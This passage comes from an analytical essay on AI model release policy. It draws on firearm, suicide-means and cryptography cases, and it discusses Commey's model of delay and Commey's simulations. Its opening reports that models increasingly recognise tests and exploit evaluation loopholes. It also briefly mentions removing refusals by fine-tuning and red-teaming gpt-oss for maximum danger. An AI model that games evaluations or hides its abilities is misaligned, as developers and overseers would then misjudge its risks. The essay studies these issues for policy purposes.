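A low score can also be misleading. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. Nobody yet knows how accurately written biology tests predict what people can do in a laboratory. In 2026 the Hewlett Foundation gave researchers $3.4 million to study that question, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026).

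Researchers have run far more trials of whether models help people do harm than of whether they help people prevent it. The design of *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) could help correct this. Each participant repairs two software flaws by hand and two with a model's help, with 30 minutes for each, and hidden tests then check whether the repairs work. A developer could run this trial alongside one in which people of similar skill try to exploit the same flaws. The results would not measure harm, but they would provide measurements of how much the model helps attackers and defenders, which people on each side now mostly guess.

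### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model can change the model before release, rather than publish it unchanged or keep it closed. Training the model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection once the weights are public, because users can train it to stop refusing. The developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it.

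The Chinese company Moonshot filtered out material about cyberattacks when training Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so filtering removed about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain. Much of the skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model worse at ordinary work.

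The reduction may matter more than it seems, since the model failed twice as often after filtering (19% of the time instead of 9.5%). If an attack needed ten steps in a row, each as hard as a task on the test, the chance of completing all ten would fall from 0.905¹⁰ ≈ 37% to 0.81¹⁰ ≈ 12%. But if attackers could repeat a failed step as often as they liked, filtering would mostly slow them down.

These scores don't show how much filtering hinders defenders, who need to understand attacks to recognize and repair the flaws behind them. They also don't show whether the reduction lasts, because attackers can train an open-weight model further on the removed material. Moonshot could test the effect on defenders by giving the filtered and unfiltered versions the same repair tasks. It could test whether the reduction lasts by having a skilled team try to restore the lost ability, as OpenAI did when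 it tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible. If the team restored it within a week but most defenders never tried to, filtering would mainly have weakened the defenders.

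## Substitutes, delay and who is held back

Withholding a model prevents harm only if the people who would have misused it can't soon get the same result another way. Researchers can study this for weapons by looking at what people do when a lethal method becomes harder to get. The number of deaths then depends on how many people switch to another method and how often that method kills.

### Suicide after a method disappears

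Until the 1960s, British homes used gas made from coal, which contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. Gas companies then gradually switched to cheaper gas without carbon monoxide. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) gives figures for England and Wales. The second row of the table is calculated by subtraction.

| Suicides in England and Wales | 1963 | 1975 | Change |
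|---|---|---|---|
| By domestic gas | 2,368 | 23 | −2,345 |
| By all other methods | 3,346 | 3,670 | +324 |
| Total | 5,714 | 3,693 | −2,021 |

If all 324 additional suicides by other methods were by people who would once have used gas, they replaced about 14% of the gas suicides. The true share could be higher, because suicides by other methods might otherwise have fallen, for instance as hospitals got better at treating overdoses. But a general improvement is unlikely to explain the whole drop in total suicides, since suicide was rising in most of Europe over the same years. The gas companies also changed the supply for commercial reasons, so the timing of the change did not depend on the suicide rate.

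In 2006 the Israeli army stopped letting most soldiers take their rifles home on weekend leave. *Decrease in Suicide Rates after a Change of Policy Reducing Access to Firearms in Adolescents* (Lubin et al., 2010) reported that suicides fell by about 40%, from an average of 28 a year to 16.5. Most of the decrease was in weekend suicides with guns. The weekday rate did not change significantly, even though soldiers still had their rifles then. The numbers are small and the study had no comparison group. The army also began other prevention measures around the same time, but those should have reduced weekday suicides too.

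A short delay can prevent a suicide rather than just postpone it. Richard Seiden's *Where Are They Now?* (1978) followed up 515 people who had been stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge and found that about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, many of them decades later. The California handgun study that Studdert led is consistent with this, since handgun owners had a much higher rate of suicide overall as well as a higher rate of gun suicide.

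### Weapons and death in assaults

In the 1950s the criminologist Marvin Wolfgang argued that most gun homicides would still have happened without a gun, because the killer would have used another weapon. Franklin Zimring, a legal scholar, tested this with Chicago police records in *Is Gun Control Likely to Reduce Violent Killings?* (1968). About 12.2% of gun attacks were fatal, roughly five times the 2.4% rate for knife attacks.

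People who choose guns may be more determined to kill, in which case they would also be deadlier with knives than other attackers are. Zimring thought most of them had no fixed intention to kill, because their attacks usually grew out of quarrels and most of the victims who died of gunshots had only one wound. Even if gun attackers were twice as deadly with knives as other knife attackers, switching to knives would reduce the deaths from 122 to 48.

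Comparing guns with other guns partly avoids this problem. Zimring found in *The Medium Is the Message* (1972) that attacks with .38 caliber guns killed roughly twice as often as attacks with smaller .22s. In *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury in Criminal Assaults* (2018), Braga and Cook repeated the comparison with shootings in Boston. The odds of death were 2.25 times as high with medium-caliber guns as with small ones, and 4.54 times as high with large ones. Caliber had no clear association with the number or location of wounds, though it probably would have if the most determined attackers had chosen the largest guns. Braga and Cook estimated that gun homicides would have been 39.5% lower if every attacker had used a small-caliber gun.

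Robbers seem to use other weapons when guns are scarce. Philip Cook found in the 1970s that cities with more guns had more gun robberies but no more robberies overall. In *Robbery Violence* (1987), he found that an increase in gun robberies came with about three times as many additional murders as an equal increase in other robberies. Taking guns away from robbers might therefore save lives even if it prevented few robberies.

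The substitute can also be worse. Gary Kleck argued that some criminals who could not get handguns would turn to rifles and shotguns, which are deadlier. Suppose 700 of Zimring's 1,000 gun attackers switched to knives and the other 300 to shotguns that killed 36 of every 100 victims. Knives would kill about 17 people and shotguns 108, for a total of about 125, slightly more than the original 122. Something similar could happen with AI if a company's refusals pushed attackers from a service that records their requests to an open model that nobody monitors.

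Some people who try to misuse AI are more easily stopped by obstacles and delays than others. A teenager who wants to make a sexual image of a classmate may give up if the first few tools refuse. But a state agency that wants a hospital's records will still want them next month, and has the staff to look for another way in.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The most widely measured substitute for a closed model is an open one that performs equally well. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, studied how long these take to appear for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, the best open model it tested, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. Open models released between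 January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. It considers the network results weaker evidence, because they come from a smaller set of tests and don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't carry out a long plan. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so well-defended real ones might be harder to attack. AISI also doubts that the lag predicts how soon open models will match the unusually large jump that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

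*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarizes tests of Kimi K3 that British and American government testers ran later that month. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. On a separate test of 41 recent software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of them. An open model can therefore be only a few months behind closed models on average and still not be a substitute for them on the hardest tasks.

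The most recent figures are for general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. By December 3 it had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. An American hospital that avoids Chinese models would therefore wait almost twice as long for the same ability as a criminal willing to use any model.

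Other measures give similar or longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of tasks models can complete. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. Developers may tune their models to public tests, which would make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. As Raschka notes, companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

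Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, expects open models to remain about six months behind closed ones and thinks this lag would give people time to prepare for dangerous open models. But six months may be plenty for a large bank and very little for a town clinic. A particular attacker may also get a substitute earlier or later than the lag suggests. A spy agency might steal a closed model's weights before any open model catches up, while a small company might be unable to run an open model that anyone can download. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3.

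### Commey's model of delay

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model around such differences. It has three groups:

- Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can look for substitutes when a developer withholds a model. They may steal weights, train a copy on a closed model's answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model.
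- Defenders include the many companies, hospitals and software maintainers that could use the model for protection.
- Opportunistic attackers mostly act only when access is easy and cheap.

Each of the first two groups has an acquisition rate, λ, for how quickly it finds an adequate substitute while the model is restricted. Commey assumes that the chance of finding one in the next month stays the same however long the group has already waited. The average wait is then 1/λ, and the chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). In Commey's main example, sophisticated attackers have a rate of 0.95 a year and wait 1.05 years on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait 1.43 years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up, so 0.50 for theft and 0.45 for foreign models would give 0.95.

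The next step is to add up how long each group has the capability under restriction, giving less weight to later years. With a discount rate *ρ*, the expected total is λ ÷ [*ρ*(λ + *ρ*)]. Commey sets *ρ* at 0.35, which gives about 2.09 discounted years for sophisticated attackers and 1.90 for defenders. The total always rises with λ, so restriction gives sophisticated attackers more access than defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster.

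But this advantage doesn't justify release, because it concerns only the gap between two groups. Publishing the weights would close that gap by giving both groups the capability at once, but sophisticated attackers would get it about a year earlier, and opportunists would get it too. Whether people would be safer depends on how much each group gains and what it does with the model.

### The gains after one year

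Commey compares how much release would increase each group's expected capability by a chosen date. If the model is equally useful to everyone, a group's gain is the chance that, without release, it would still have no substitute by then. The table shows these gains after one year, using the rates from the main example.

| Group | Acquisition rate | Chance of a substitute within a year | Gain from release |
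|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 61% | e^(−0.95) ≈ 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | e^(−0.70) ≈ 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | near 0 | near 0 | nearly 1.0 |

Defenders gain more from release than sophisticated attackers do, as advocates of open models would expect. But opportunists gain about twice as much as defenders, because they had almost no other way to get the capability. If each group's use counts equally, the two groups of attackers together gain 1.39 units and defenders gain 0.50. Release therefore breaks even only if a unit of capability prevents 1.39 ÷ 0.50 ≈ 2.8 times as much harm when defenders use it as it causes when attackers use it. Any loss from being unable to recall published weights would raise this figure.

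(Commey's own example makes the model slightly more useful to attackers, with values of 1.10 for sophisticated attackers and 0.95 for defenders. Their gains are then 0.43 and 0.47, so defenders' lead almost disappears.)

The break-even figure of 2.8 depends heavily on the opportunists. If they did only a tenth as much harm with the model as sophisticated attackers, the total would fall to 0.39 + 0.10 = 0.49, and defenders' use would have to be worth only about as much as attackers' use. The figure also rises over time, from about 2.1 three months after release to about 8.6 after three years, because by then most defenders would have found a substitute anyway, while opportunists still would not.

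However, a near-zero rate for opportunists is hard to reconcile with a lag of a few months, because the next equally capable open model would reach them too. Suppose that, in addition to the other routes, a rival will publish such a model at an unpredictable time, six months away on average. The chance that it hasn't appeared after a year is e^(−2) ≈ 14%, so the three gains shrink to about 0.05, 0.07 and 0.14. The break-even figure is still 2.8, but the first developer's decision to publish makes much less difference.

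If a hostile state already has an equally good model, release adds nothing to what that state can do. In that case, Commey weighs the help to defenders and any other benefits against opportunistic misuse and irreversible loss. Bad actors with fewer resources, however, might have no model unless someone published one. Supporters of open models have the hostile state in mind and overlook these weaker actors when they say that if AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have it.

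Defenders can also find substitutes faster than attackers. In another of Commey's examples, sophisticated attackers have a rate of 0.2 and defenders a rate of 1.5, perhaps because defenders can buy vetted access. After a year, release would add 0.82 for the attackers and 0.22 for the defenders, so the attackers would gain about 3.7 times as much.

All these rates are illustrative assumptions. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured:

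- how long sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate substitute by any route
- how long defenders of different kinds need, and what it costs them to get and legally use one
- how long it takes to turn access into protection that works and is in place
- how many attackers could act only after an easy public release, and how much harm they would do
- how much protection wider participation adds, and how the cost of turning the capability into an attack compares with the cost of turning it into protection
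- how often closed services refuse legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether sensitive material can stay on the defender's own computers

Refusals are probably the easiest to measure, since companies could send the same real incident files to several services and record which ones refuse. Opportunists are much harder to count before a release, because most of them haven't tried anything yet.

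Defenders who rely on closed models can also lose access to them. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Anthropic's June 2026 withdrawal cut off businesses and governments in allied countries without warning or contractual remedy. A developer that counts on vetted access to protect hospitals abroad should account for the chance that the hospitals will lose that access during an attack.

### Letting defenders go first

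A defender-first window gives selected defenders the model before the public gets it. It works only if they finish putting protection in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If *μ* is the rate at which a typical selected defender finishes and *τ* is the length of the window in years, Commey calculates the chance of success as

*μ* ÷ (*μ* + λ) × [1 − e^(−(*μ* + λ)*τ*)].

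The fraction is the chance that the defender finishes before attackers find a substitute, given unlimited time. The part in brackets lowers that chance to account for the limited window. In the main example *μ* is 2.5, so a defender takes about five months on average, and attackers again have a rate of 0.95. The chance of success is 42% for a three-month window and 70% for a one-year window. Even a longer window could not raise it above 72%, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first.

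If attackers could get an equal model in four months on average, as the general lag might suggest, a one-year window would succeed only about 45% of the time, and a longer window would barely raise that rate. Helping defenders work faster would then do much more than postponing the release. In one of Commey's examples, where defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, a one-year window succeeds 11% of the time.

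Releasing a model's weights shortly after opening it as a service achieves little by this measure. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after opening its service. Even if only defenders had been able to use the service, each would have had about a 7% chance of finishing in time at the main example's rates.

The formula covers one defender at a time, so it doesn't measure how many people the selected defenders protect. A window that includes the ten largest software companies may do little for a clinic that runs an old program from a small supplier. Commey therefore recommends ending a window when defenders reach set milestones rather than on a fixed date. Examples of these milestones are tested patches and support for organizations that can't make repairs themselves.

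Publishing a repair can also give attackers a head start. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Defenders have to get fixes for flaws like these to users very soon after the details become public, or the delay may help attackers instead.

### The withheld cryptography findings

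Two AI developers are now trying to give defenders a head start with a discovery instead of a model. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The companies told the US government first, have restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods.

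On December 2, before the announcement, the National Security Agency publicly urged operators of American national security systems to move faster to the newer standards. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), also signed by Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, supported the government's advice the same day. Some companies knew more than the public did. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, as saying that the company had been briefed but could not yet share all the details.

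Withholding hurts defenders less here than it would with a model that finds flaws in software. A hospital needs such a model, or someone who has one, to find the flaws in its own programs. To protect itself against the cryptographic weaknesses, it mainly needs to know to switch to existing standards. Attackers would gain much more from the methods than defenders would. Withholding does prevent independent cryptographers from checking the findings or judging how urgent the switch is for a particular system.

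The warning gives attackers some information too. Tsai also quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who inferred from the government's advice which widely used algorithms were probably affected. It would be hard to tell millions of organizations what to replace without revealing the affected algorithms to attackers.

The head start will help less if somebody else makes the same discovery soon. Two companies have already made it separately, which suggests that a third with similar models could. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that American labs are not the only ones doing such research. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and their most critical systems sooner. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives the federal government's deadline as 2030 and quotes a security executive who expects organizations with little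 money or staff to have the most trouble keeping up.

Commey's formula gives a rough estimate of how much this difference matters. Suppose a hostile group would need two years on average to rediscover the weaknesses, and nobody plans to publish them. An organization that takes six months on average to switch has an 80% chance of switching before the group succeeds, and one that takes four years has a 33% chance. Even a prompt switch can't protect messages that an attacker has already copied. The National Security Agency warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

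Anthropic handled another set of findings differently. Knodel (2026) reports in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that the company shared research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the new standards, privately in November and then published it. According to Otto, Anthropic said the research did not lead to a practical break but left it somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. Publishing that result gives researchers a reason to examine the new standards while organizations are still adopting them, and gives attackers nothing they can use yet.

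Outsiders can't yet estimate how long the head start on the withheld findings will last. Anthropic and OpenAI have also kept the exact dates of their discoveries private, so nobody else can work out how far apart the two labs were or how long a third might need.

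## Reporting results that depend on assumptions

Most studies of carry laws used the same FBI crime records and still reached opposite conclusions, partly because the researchers had to make choices that the data could not settle. VerBruggen lists several. Researchers can use figures for states, counties or cities. They can control for unemployment, income, poverty or some combination, and analyze either the number of crimes or the logarithm of the crime rate. They can assume that a law has its full effect at once or that the effect grows over time. Economic theory doesn't help much, because it holds that criminals weigh costs against benefits but doesn't specify which variables measure either.

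James Q. Wilson, a member of the National Research Council committee, thought results from models without control variables deserved no attention. The other members answered that everyone wanted control variables, but that no statistical test could identify the right set and reasonable sets gave different results.

### Hundreds of models for one law

In *Model Uncertainty and the Effect of Shall-Issue Right-to-Carry Laws on Crime* (2015), Durlauf, Navarro and Rivers thought Wilson had the better argument, because researchers can estimate many plausible models and compare how well they fit the data. They used county data for 1979 to 2000 from Lott's website and combined the main modeling options in the literature with a few of their own to produce 624 models each for violent and property crime. For each model, they calculated how much crime would have changed over three years if every state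 had adopted a right-to-carry law in 1998.

They then discarded the half of the models that weighted counties by population, because the best of these fit worse than the worst unweighted model. Researchers usually weight by population because crime rates in small places are noisier. But the average county has over 100,000 people, so this noise is small compared with the other differences between counties. Their finding doesn't address RAND's argument for weighting, which was about whether a study should describe the average resident or the average place. Discarding the weighted models also affected the results, since those models were more likely to show that the laws increased crime.

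About half of the remaining 312 models showed an increase in crime, and the other half showed a decrease. The estimates ranged from −15% to +26% for violent crime and from −19% to +35% for property crime. The table shows how much the main choices affected the estimates for violent crime.

| Choice | Effect on the violent-crime estimate |
|---|---|
| Whether to allow for crime itself influencing carry laws and arrest rates | Allowing for it raised the estimate by 5.6 percentage points on average and usually changed a decrease to an increase |
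| How the law's effect develops over time | A single lasting change gave the largest decreases, and an immediate change plus a new trend gave the largest increases |
| Whether to control for 36 demographic groups or 12 | Less than 1 point on average |
| Whether to allow for each year separately or for a steady trend in each region | 0.25 points on average |

By contrast, Ayres and Donohue had found that using fewer demographic controls changed the estimates considerably and sometimes reversed their sign.

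The most influential choice is also hard to check. Rising crime may lead states to pass carry laws. To allow for this, Durlauf and colleagues, like Lott, used a prediction of where the laws would be in force. They based the prediction on the Republican share of the last presidential vote, so their results would be misleading if Republican areas also tend to change their prison sentences or policing.

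Model averaging combines the estimates into one, giving more weight to models that fit better. In the Bayesian version, each model's weight is

*prior* × *fit* ÷ (the sum of *prior* × *fit* over all the models).

The prior is how probable the researcher thought the model was before analyzing the data. The fit is how probable the data are if the model is true, which penalizes unnecessary complexity. Suppose one model estimates that a law raises crime by 4%, another estimates that it cuts crime by 10%, and the first fits nine times as well. With equal priors, the weighted average is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = +2.6%. A researcher who had thought the second model nine times as probable would weight the two models equally and get −3%.

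Durlauf and colleagues gave all their models equal priors. For violent crime, two models received 90.1% and 9.9% of the weight, and they differed only in whether they controlled for gun ownership. The averaged estimate was a 2.1% increase in the first year, growing to 6.4% in the third. For property crime, a single model received practically all the weight. Its estimate was a 12% decrease in the first year, shrinking to about 8% by the third.

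Averaging therefore came close to picking a single model, and the choice depended on a technical assumption about the likely size of the models' coefficients. When the researchers changed that assumption, different models of violent crime received the most weight, and their estimated effects were close to zero.

Another weakness of the property-crime result is that its model allows only an immediate change followed by a straight-line trend. Suppose crime is falling by 4 points a year, but after a law passes it falls by only 2 points a year for two years and then stays level. The law has only made things worse, but the straight line that best fits the level at passage and the next four years starts 0.8 points too low, so the model shows an immediate benefit.

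Durlauf and colleagues concluded that the evidence for an average effect in either direction "seems weak". But in the edition of its review that VerBruggen quotes, RAND counted the journal version of their paper as one of two studies that found a significant increase in violent crime. Anyone who read only RAND's rating would not learn that half the models had estimated a decrease.

### Bounds on the effect

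Another approach is to keep one assumption and work out how wrong it could be before the conclusion changes. *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?* (Manski and Pepper, 2018) does this for three assumptions that researchers use to estimate what crime would have been without a law. In an invented example, a state's crime rate falls from 220 to 200 after it adopts a law, while a comparison state's falls from 200 to 170. The last column of the table shows the possible effects if each assumption could be wrong by up to 15.

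| Assumption about the adopting state without the law | Implied crime rate | Estimated effect | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its crime rate would not have changed | 220 | 200 − 220 = −20 | −35 to −5 |
| Its crime rate would have equaled the comparison state's | 170 | 200 − 170 = +30 | +15 to +45 |
| Its crime rate would have fallen by 30, as the comparison state's did | 190 | 200 − 190 = +10 | −5 to +25 |

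Difference-in-differences assumes that crime would have fallen by the same amount in both states without the law. It fell by 20 in the state that adopted the law and by 30 in the comparison state, so the estimated effect is a rise of 10. If the trends could have differed by up to 15 without the law, the effect lies between a fall of 5 and a rise of 25. If they could have differed by at most 5, the effect is a rise of between 5 and 15. The data support a rise only if we assume that the trends would have differed by less than 10.

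The table also shows why a range can be misleading. Assuming no change over time gives a range entirely below zero, while assuming equal crime rates gives one entirely above it. At least one of these assumptions must be wrong by 25 or more, so a limit of 15 on the error is too strict for at least one of them.

Manski and Pepper applied this approach to Virginia, which adopted a right-to-carry law, and to Maryland and Illinois. Under weak assumptions, they could not tell whether Virginia's law had raised or lowered crime. Under stronger assumptions that they considered reasonable, the law appeared to increase some crimes and decrease others, and its effect on some crimes changed over time. A single figure for the law's effect on crime would hide these differences.

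The results depend on how large an error the researcher allows, so that choice needs a justification. One way to justify it is to compare the allowed error with how much the states' trends differed before the law. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of recent methods, describes how the economists Rambachan and Roth turned this idea, which builds on Manski and Pepper's work, into a standard check. The check finds the breakdown value, which is the smallest multiple of the largest pre-law difference that the post-law difference would have to reach for the result to be consistent with no effect.

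In the example, suppose the largest earlier difference was 8. Ignoring chance, the estimated rise of 10 has a breakdown value of 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25. If chance could have moved the estimate by 6 either way, a difference in trends of only 4 could explain the rest of the rise, and the breakdown value drops to about 0.5. Some published results are far more fragile. *High Volume Low Complexity Surgical Hubs in England* (2026), a study of hospital productivity, reports a breakdown value of about 0.06, so a difference in trends only 6% as large as the worst earlier one could account for its finding.

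Researchers could use the same check in a study of GLM-5.3 that compared exposed and less exposed software packages. Suppose the study found 200 extra break-ins a month, and the gap between the two groups had never changed by more than 80 during the baseline year. The breakdown value would be 200 divided by 80, or 2.5. It would fall to about 1.6 after subtracting a margin of 70 for chance from the 200.

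More commonly, researchers test whether earlier trends differed and proceed as usual if the test finds no difference. With few years of data, the test can easily miss a real difference. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) adds that the usual confidence intervals are not valid for studies that pass such a test.

People may also react to a law before it takes effect, as gun owners may have done in the states Parker studied. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) varies the assumptions about early reactions and trends together to find the combinations at which a conclusion stops holding. If early reactions had already lowered crime by 4 in the adopting state's "before" figure, the estimated rise of 10 would really be 6, and a difference in trends of 6 would be enough to cancel it.

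### Whether wide bounds are any use

One objection to reporting a range is that a legislature has to vote yes or no, and it can't tell from a range of −5 to +25 which to choose. Manski observes in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* that many researchers still report single figures, even though these may rest on "fragile foundations".

Bounds show which assumption a conclusion depends on. Suppose the estimate is +10, but its sign depends on whether the two states' trends would have differed by less than 10. A legislator who knows this can ask whether the comparison state hired more police that year, or whether crack reached the two states at different times, rather than simply accepting or rejecting the figure. A single figure is no more informative than bounds if its precision comes from an assumption that nobody has checked.

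A range that includes zero can still help someone decide whether to adopt a law. If the law would change the number of crimes by between −5 and +25, adopting it could cause as many as 25 extra crimes, while rejecting it would miss a reduction of at most 5. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a large mistake would reject the law. This reasoning depends on the limits of the range, and a wide range symmetrical around zero wouldn't favor either choice.

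### Commey's simulations

Durlauf and colleagues could use crime data to weight their models. Nobody has comparable data on releases of AI models, so Commey used simulations to explore how the best policy changes with the assumptions. The simulations extend the model of delay to compare four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Each policy's score is its benefits minus its harms over time. At Commey's starting values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scored best (−1.07), slightly better than open weights with safeguards (−1.11).

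Commey then varied 13 inputs, including how quickly attackers find substitutes and how much opportunistic misuse occurs. The simulations tested 2,048 combinations within each of three sets of ranges. Every policy was best for some combinations, but the shares depended strongly on the ranges:

| Best policy | Narrow ranges | Middle ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 7.7% | 18.3% | 32.3% |
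| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 0.5% | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| Defender-first window or open weights with safeguards | 91.8% | 74.9% | 57.1% |

Open weights with safeguards had the largest share each time. Its share was 43.6% with the middle ranges and 33.4% with the wide ones, where it was barely ahead of controlled access.

The 43.6% is the share of simulated combinations in which releasing weights with safeguards was best. A supporter of open models could quote it as the probability that this option is best, but Commey warns against this because the share depends on which combinations the simulations included. Nobody knows whether the combinations with severe misuse are more or less likely than the others.

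The simulations are more useful for finding out which assumptions matter. With the middle ranges, controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. Its share fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the other benefits of release, such as privacy and competition, increased. Commey's paper is mainly about how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes, but this had a smaller effect. The share fell from 25.3% to 12.9% as attackers became faster. Commey kept some assumptions fixed, including the discount rate and how the policies rank on those other benefits, so the results may be more sensitive to the assumptions than the table suggests.

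In a simpler version of the model, Commey derives the exact point at which release becomes better than controlled access. Suppose sophisticated attackers would do 100 units of harm if they had the model from the start. Apart from that harm, release would be worth 30 units, which is what defenders and other users gain minus opportunistic misuse and the cost of being unable to recall the weights. If attackers find substitutes at a rate λ and the discount rate is *ρ*, withholding the model prevents a share *ρ* ÷ (λ + *ρ*) of their harm. The two policies are equally good when

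100 × *ρ* ÷ (λ + *ρ*) = 30.

With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, the threshold λ is about 0.82 a year, which means attackers would take about 15 months on average to find a substitute. Release is better if they would find one sooner than that, and otherwise controlled access is better. The threshold would fall to about nine months if the other net benefits were worth 20 instead of 30, and rise to about 23 months if they were worth 40.

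AISI found that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. Comparing that lag with these thresholds doesn't show that release is better because, as Commey points out, the lag doesn't measure how long any particular group needs to get a usable substitute. If the substitute is a rival's open model, it would also reach defenders and opportunists, so the 30 units would change too.

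### Reporting a release estimate

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights or offer the model only through its service. Its analysts expect attackers to use the published model in 100 break-ins that shut down hospitals over the next year. They think between 50% and 90% of these shutdowns would have happened anyway, and that defenders would use the weights to prevent between 15 and 45 others. The table shows the net effect of publishing, where a plus sign means more shutdowns.

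| Shutdowns that would have happened anyway | 15 prevented | 30 prevented | 45 prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +35 | +20 | +5 |
| 60% | +25 | +10 | −5 |
| 70% | +15 | 0 | −15 |
| 90% | −5 | −20 | −35 |

If the analysts' best guesses are 60% and 30, they could report "10 additional shutdowns", but a more useful report would include:

- **The range:** Publishing could lead to anything from 35 fewer shutdowns to 35 more. The best estimate is 10 more.
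- **The assumption that flips the sign:** If defenders prevent 30 shutdowns, publishing does net harm only if less than 70% of the attackers' shutdowns would have happened anyway.
- **The evidence for that assumption:** The 60% comes from investigators' judgments about 40 earlier break-ins, none of which involved a model this capable. It is weak evidence for choosing 60% over 70%.

This shows the developer what to investigate next. The developer could give a skilled team the best existing open model and have them repeat 100 simulated break-ins that another team carried out with the new model. If the team succeeded in 80 of them, the result would favor publishing as long as defenders prevented more than 20 shutdowns, at least for attackers of similar skill.

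Commey recommends that a release memo also give each group's chance of getting the capability with and without release, and state which events would reopen the decision. Examples include new foreign model weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, and a failure to deliver promised protections.

Analysts should choose the ranges and publish their reasons before they calculate the result, because ranges are as easy to manipulate as control variables. If the developer's analysts assumed that 75% to 90% of the shutdowns would have happened anyway and kept the number prevented at 30, they could report that publishing would prevent a net 5 to 20 shutdowns. The arithmetic would be correct, but the report would no longer show that publishing might do net harm.

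## Who funds the research and who holds the data

A developer that wants to publish a model has a reason to choose favorable ranges for its estimates of harm and benefit, and its own employees usually set those ranges. Firearm research has had similar problems for thirty years. Congress cut funding for scientists it suspected of campaigning and closed some of the most useful records. Private donors with strong views on gun laws became a more important source of funding.

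### The Dickey Amendment

In the early 1990s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) funded research on gun injuries, including Kellermann's study of homicides at home. Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, wanted to end this funding. In a House debate on July 11, 1996, he called the CDC's work "federally funded political advocacy" (Congressional Record, 1996). He accused the agency of promoting gun control through seminars and staff, and quoted an official who hoped to find "a socially acceptable form of gun control". He also cited experts at Harvard and Columbia medical schools who thought the research too biased and full of errors to count as science.

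Nita Lowey, a Democrat from New York, answered that the program had passed three reviews, one of them by the National Academy of Sciences. She accused the National Rifle Association of trying to suppress facts about gun violence.

The Dickey Amendment bars the CDC from spending injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control", but it doesn't mention research. David Obey, a Wisconsin Democrat, told the House that he and a Republican colleague had sponsored this wording and that he had voted against an earlier proposal by Dickey to restrict the research itself. The committee's report accepted that the CDC might need to collect data on gun violence.

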